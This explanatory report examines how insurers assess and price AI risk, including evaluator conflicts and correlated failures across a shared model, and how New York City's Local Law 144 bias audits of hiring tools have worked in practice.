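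A companion study matched the types of AI risk against 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven insurance products covered model drift, but the researchers found no recorded incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Insurers may be covering a risk in drift that rarely hurts anyone, or drift may rarely make the news because a lender whose model slowly gets worse has no single event for journalists to report. Leung and colleagues caution that incident counts don't show how often clients claim or how much the claims cost.

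### When the evaluator also sells the policy

Armilla earns money when a client buys insurance, so it has a reason to pass a doubtful system. The usual reply is that a lenient insurer has to pay the resulting claims. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes a version of this argument in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He is responding to proposals for governments to license private organisations that would compete to certify AI developers. Weil would rather require developers to carry liability insurance, because insurers would be risking their own capital on their assessments.

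That reply works better for an ordinary insurer than for Armilla, which assesses the risk while others carry it. Still, Chaucer and the other insurers have good reason to watch what Armilla does with their money, and could stop backing it if its judgement proved poor. Tom Graham of Chaucer told the Financial Times that his company would refuse to cover systems it considered too prone to breakdown. Chaucer and Greenlight Re, another of the warranty's backers, both own shares in Armilla, according to Armilla AI, so they gain from sales but also bear losses on bad policies.

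There is a second conflict, which the insurers' capital makes worse. The evaluation sets the level of performance that the AI has to fall below before the policy pays, and anyone who bears the losses would prefer that level to be low. If a chatbot scores 95%, a threshold of 88% leaves the client to absorb a much larger decline than a threshold of 94% would. According to the Financial Times, the insurer would judge whether the AI had fallen short. A client might be happy for Armilla to decide whether to offer a policy, but want somebody else to measure the chatbot when there is a claim.

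### Many clients, one model

An insurer that knew each system's exact chance of failure still wouldn't know how many might fail at once. Suppose it sells 100 warranties for $4,000 each, and each has a 4% chance of a $100,000 claim in a given year. It collects $400,000 and expects to pay about the same amount on four claims. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more claims is below 1%.

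Now suppose all 100 products run on the same language model and fail only when that model does. The average is still four claims a year, but the insurer has none in 24 years out of 25 and 100 in the other. In that year it owes $10 million and has collected $400,000 in premiums. There is a 66% chance that it will go ten years without a claim, and its managers may well conclude that they have been charging too much.

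Real products fall somewhere between these cases, since two companies can build quite different software on the same model. But there are few major model suppliers. Leung and colleagues call this concentration the one genuinely new problem in insuring AI, and they found no public product that covered losses accumulated across clients. Armilla's limits don't remove the danger either. A cap of $5 million per model restricts what one client can collect, but if the same fault led to claims at the limit from 100 clients, the claims would total $500 million.

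Evaluation can help here. An assessor who asks which upstream model a product uses lets the insurer count how many of its policies depend on that supplier. The insurer can then stop selling such policies, charge more or buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) before the total gets too large. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to respond first with lower limits or exclusions for failures at a model supplier, perhaps alongside pools in which companies share some of the risk.

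### How other insurers deal with the same problem

Munich Re's approach is the closest to Armilla's. Michael Berger told Lin that he needs an estimate of uncertainty to set a price, and Munich Re's own research scientists produce it. The client guarantees its AI's performance to its own customers, and Munich Re backs each guarantee up to a limit. Its premiums rise as the client uses the AI more. In one case CSIS mentions, Munich Re itself evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance. A large reinsurer has relied on evaluation for years, independently of Armilla, which is good evidence that evaluation helps with pricing. But Munich Re does the evaluation in-house, so its example doesn't support the claim that the evaluator must be independent of the insurer.

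The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that appeared in July 2025, begins with a written standard, AIUC-1, which sets out safeguards for AI agents (systems that take actions with little supervision). *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that auditors then try to make the agent invent facts, leak data or behave dangerously, and that the result affects the price of insurance. A shared standard makes it easier to compare clients than Armilla's custom-made tests do. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, defends independent testing by noting that Toyota doesn't run the crash tests on its cars. But car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash ratings have influenced car design for decades. The example supports testing by somebody other than the manufacturer and suggests that insurers can pay for good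 tests.

Kvist also hopes that cheaper cover will persuade companies to build safer agents. The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI safety in a way that does this. The Institute for Law & AI published a more optimistic reply, but even there the effect depends on many conditions being met first.

Some insurers cover AI on much less evidence. Beazley's underwriters ask clients structured questions about how they govern AI, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, CSIS reports. Other insurers limit how much they pay for AI-related losses. A general technology policy worth $5 million might pay no more than $25,000 for them, according to Preet Gill of Lockton. That is 0.5% of the total, so the insurer loses little if it misjudges the risk. These policies are evidence against the claim that nobody can price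 AI without testing it, but they also suggest that an insurer that hasn't tested a system may offer very little cover.

An insurer that doesn't want to guess at the risk of AI can exclude it. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. The law firm Fenwick notes that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to use it. Where one does, a company loses the same cover whether or not it has tested its chatbot.

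## What did New York City's hiring law ask of auditors, and what did its audits show?

Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit comparing how often a hiring tool favours people of each sex, race and ethnicity, but it sets no limit on how unequal the results can be. Few employers have published an audit. About half of the audits that researchers found contained at least one gap large enough to suggest discrimination under a federal rule of thumb, and most were missing data on the race or sex of some applicants.

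New York City was the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023. Testing companies such as Armilla could expect customers who were legally required to buy audits.

### What employers and auditors have to do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, sort or recommend job applicants or employees seeking promotion, if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's final rules, from April 2023, define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

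Suppose two shops score applicants with the same program. One gives the score 40% of the weight, and the interview and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it doesn't.

The law applies only when a person has applied for a job linked to an office in the city. It exempts software that only looks for people to invite to apply, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions.

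An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool and which qualifications it assesses. The notice has to explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

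These duties fall on employers and employment agencies. A vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use, but if the audit uses other employers' data, a customer that has already used the tool must contribute its own. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

The rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. They disqualify anyone who:

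- has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool;
- works, at any point during the audit, for the vendor or for an employer that wants to use the tool;
- has, at any point during the audit, a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them.

The audit fee presumably doesn't count as a financial interest, since otherwise no paid auditor could qualify. The department doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them, so an employer has to judge for itself whether its auditor qualifies.

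The law was still in effect in August 2026, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but doesn't amend the audit requirement.

### How an auditor calculates the result

The required arithmetic is short:

- **Selection rate** = the number of people in a group whom the tool selects ÷ the number in that group who applied.
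- **Scoring rate** = the number of people in a group who score above the median for all applicants ÷ the number in that group with a score.
- **Impact ratio** = a group's selection or scoring rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate.

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the women's impact ratio is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

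Under the four-fifths rule, American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*. The tool in the example would have had to select at least 48 women to meet this threshold. But the rule is a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer has broken discrimination law.

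Local Law 144 doesn't use even this threshold. An employer whose tool scores 0.70 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the law requires no specific action after a poor result, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

The ratio also doesn't show how much chance contributed. With 200 men and 200 women, a gap as large as the one in the example would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. If the tool had selected 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio would be similar, at 0.67, but chance could easily explain the gap. One of New York City's own worked examples includes a group of four men, three of whom score above the median, for a ratio of 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but those four men make up 2.4%.

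Another weakness of scoring rates is that few employers interview everyone above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.25.

Even at the right stage, a fair-looking impact ratio doesn't show that a tool assesses applicants well, because a program that picked them at random would usually score close to 1.00 in a large sample. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, argue that the ratio alone is "limited and misleading" as a test of fairness. They point out that a model's ranking doesn't show who eventually got the job. Their company, Eticas, gains if employers agree, because it sells a fuller audit that covers more of the hiring process as well as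 a cheap one that meets the law.

### Armilla's bias audits

Armilla AI was advertising bias audits before enforcement began. Its *AI Assessment and Auditing* offered an independent audit using automated tests, with a report and a public summary containing the rates and ratios the city requires. Its *Third Party AI Risk* made the same offer to large companies that buy AI. Armilla also advises clients on fixing their models, but an auditor that works on the model itself could lose its independence under the city's rules.

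Armilla AI also published an unsigned article, *AI Audits Are Coming to HR* (2023). It is dated March 2023 but was apparently written in 2022, since it places the law's passage "in November of last year" and treats January 2023 as still to come. Its main criticism is that the law didn't define an audit or set clear criteria for bias thresholds, which left room for inadequate testing. The final rules later addressed part of this by prescribing the calculations. They set no threshold, so that part of the criticism still holds, though the criticism also served the interests of a company selling more thorough tests.

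The author correctly noted that employers, not vendors, were responsible for compliance, but predicted that the market would put pressure on vendors too. This seems to have happened to hireEZ, which sells recruiting software. In a testimonial for Armilla AI, hireEZ's legal counsel, Walter Zhang, says the assessment helped the company "voluntarily align" with rules such as Local Law 144, which doesn't require vendors to get audits, and answer customers' questions. The assessment also covered tools for sourcing, or finding possible candidates, which the city exempts if the people haven't applied. hireEZ lists audit reports for three products and says its technologies make no employment decisions.

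Armilla AI's *Applicant Scoring Vendor* (2024) describes another case, a bias audit for an unnamed company, in which Armilla inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. Armilla says it compared outcomes in line with the law's methodology, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had stated in June 2023 that auditors cannot use inferred demographic data.

The ban matters because wrong guesses tend to make a gap look smaller. Suppose that software in the earlier example randomly mislabelled the sex of one applicant in five. The group labelled "men" would contain 160 men and 40 women, and the group labelled "women" would contain 160 women and 40 men. The expected selection rates would be 28.2% and 22.8%, so the ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.81 and satisfy the four-fifths rule. Real software may make fewer mistakes, but random mistakes would still move the ratio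 towards 1. Armilla also says its assessment convinced regulators that the platform complied with the law, but it doesn't name the regulators or publish the results.

### Few employers posted an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the students had missed anything. They confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

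The other 253 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. Nobody outside the company can tell these cases apart, which the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to them, 23 said the law didn't apply. The sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell students, so the results are less informative about shops and warehouses.

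Interviews suggest that many employers chose the narrow reading. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) spoke to 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023 and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

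An employer can have a rational, if unattractive, reason to do that. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.70 gives evidence to anyone who wants to bring such a case. The published audits therefore probably show better results than the unpublished ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 different reports the researchers analysed were below 0.8.

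### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues made a much larger collection. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for audits posted between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

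The 53% is much higher than nine in 386 partly because it is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, not the share of ratios that were low. A full audit on the city's model has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If nine ratios in 386 were low and they fell at random, about 40% of such audits would contain at least one. A single low ratio in a small group may also be due to chance, so 53% isn't the share of tools that discriminate.

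Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to count them but leaves them out of the ratios. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated what the ratios would be if all the applicants with missing information belonged to one group.

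If the earlier example had 100 more applicants of unknown sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 42 out of 300, or 14%, and the ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.47. If the tool had selected all 100 women, their rate would be 47%, well above the men's. Using the pessimistic assumption, the researchers found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants probably don't all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Readers can't conclude from either figure that the tools discriminate, but they can't rule it out from the audits.

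The data behind some audits had other flaws. About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, the preferred source under the rules, and 16% used test data. One auditor generated fake scores with a random-number function, so the scores did not measure how the tool treated anyone.

Real records can be hard to interpret too, because vendors may pool data from many employers. Idiro Analytics' *Fit Score Gen 1 AEDT Audit Report* (2026), which the reinsurer Swiss Re hosts on its website, covers a tool made by the software company Phenom. It reports a ratio of 0.97 for men, based on 11.7 million applicants. That many people can't all have applied to Swiss Re, and the pooled ratio could hide a large gap at any one employer.

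Vendors nonetheless present the results as a pass. Eightfold says in *Responsible AI* (2026) that its matching model "passed" an audit by BABL AI that also covered governance and risk assessment. The law sets no pass mark, so any pass mark must come from the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and they found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

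### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and identified at least 17 possible breaches of the law's requirements, which are not findings of biased hiring.

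The department had relied on complaints, and in June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that it hadn't received a significant number (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. Applicants would also struggle to know when to complain, since an employer that wrongly decides its tool is exempt won't tell them about the tool.

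Mayuga also said that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new money to acquire it. According to DLA Piper, the department didn't consult the city's technology office when deciding on possible violations, although that office had advised on the rules. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI would benefit from stronger enforcement, since it produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

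### Did the law create much demand?

The legal duty alone seems to have created a small market. In about 16 months, the 11 auditors that Gerchick and colleagues identified produced 44 public reports, and the three busiest firms accounted for more than half. Unpublished audits would raise the total by an unknown amount. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers avoided the duty by giving up the tools.

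Requests from customers are a separate source of demand, and may last longer. HiredScore, another vendor, says the law doesn't cover its products but that it routinely runs bias audits anyway. Like hireEZ, it has to sell to employers who may worry about discrimination claims whether or not the city fines anyone. The law probably helped by giving those employers a standard question to ask and a standard number to request. It's hard to separate customer demand from the law's influence, since a customer may be asking only because it has a legal duty itself. hireEZ's statement shows that customers were asking, but not how many or whether any refused to buy without an audit.

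### How a bias audit differs from an assessment for insurance

A bias audit lets outsiders see how a tool's results differ between groups. An insurer needs to estimate what the tool could cost it.

| | Bias audit under Local Law 144 | Assessment for insurance |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Differences in selection or scoring by sex, race and ethnicity | The likelihood and cost of failures, including bias, inaccuracy and fragility |
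| Who sets the method | The city sets the minimum calculations | The insurer or its agent |
| Who reads it | Anyone who finds the published summary | Mainly the underwriter and the client |
| After a poor result | The employer publishes it and may keep using the tool, unless another law forbids that | The insurer may refuse cover, charge more or change the terms |

An insurer can't rely on a bias audit alone, even to judge the risk of discrimination claims. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and people can sue over discrimination on either basis. Software that automatically rejects older applicants could have perfect impact ratios for sex and race. Wright and colleagues mention iTutorGroup, which agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that did this to older applicants.

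Repeating the audits each year could help an underwriter detect drift. But Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to use data from the same period as before. An underwriter would need to ask for recent records from the client's own hiring, including applicants with no recorded race or sex.
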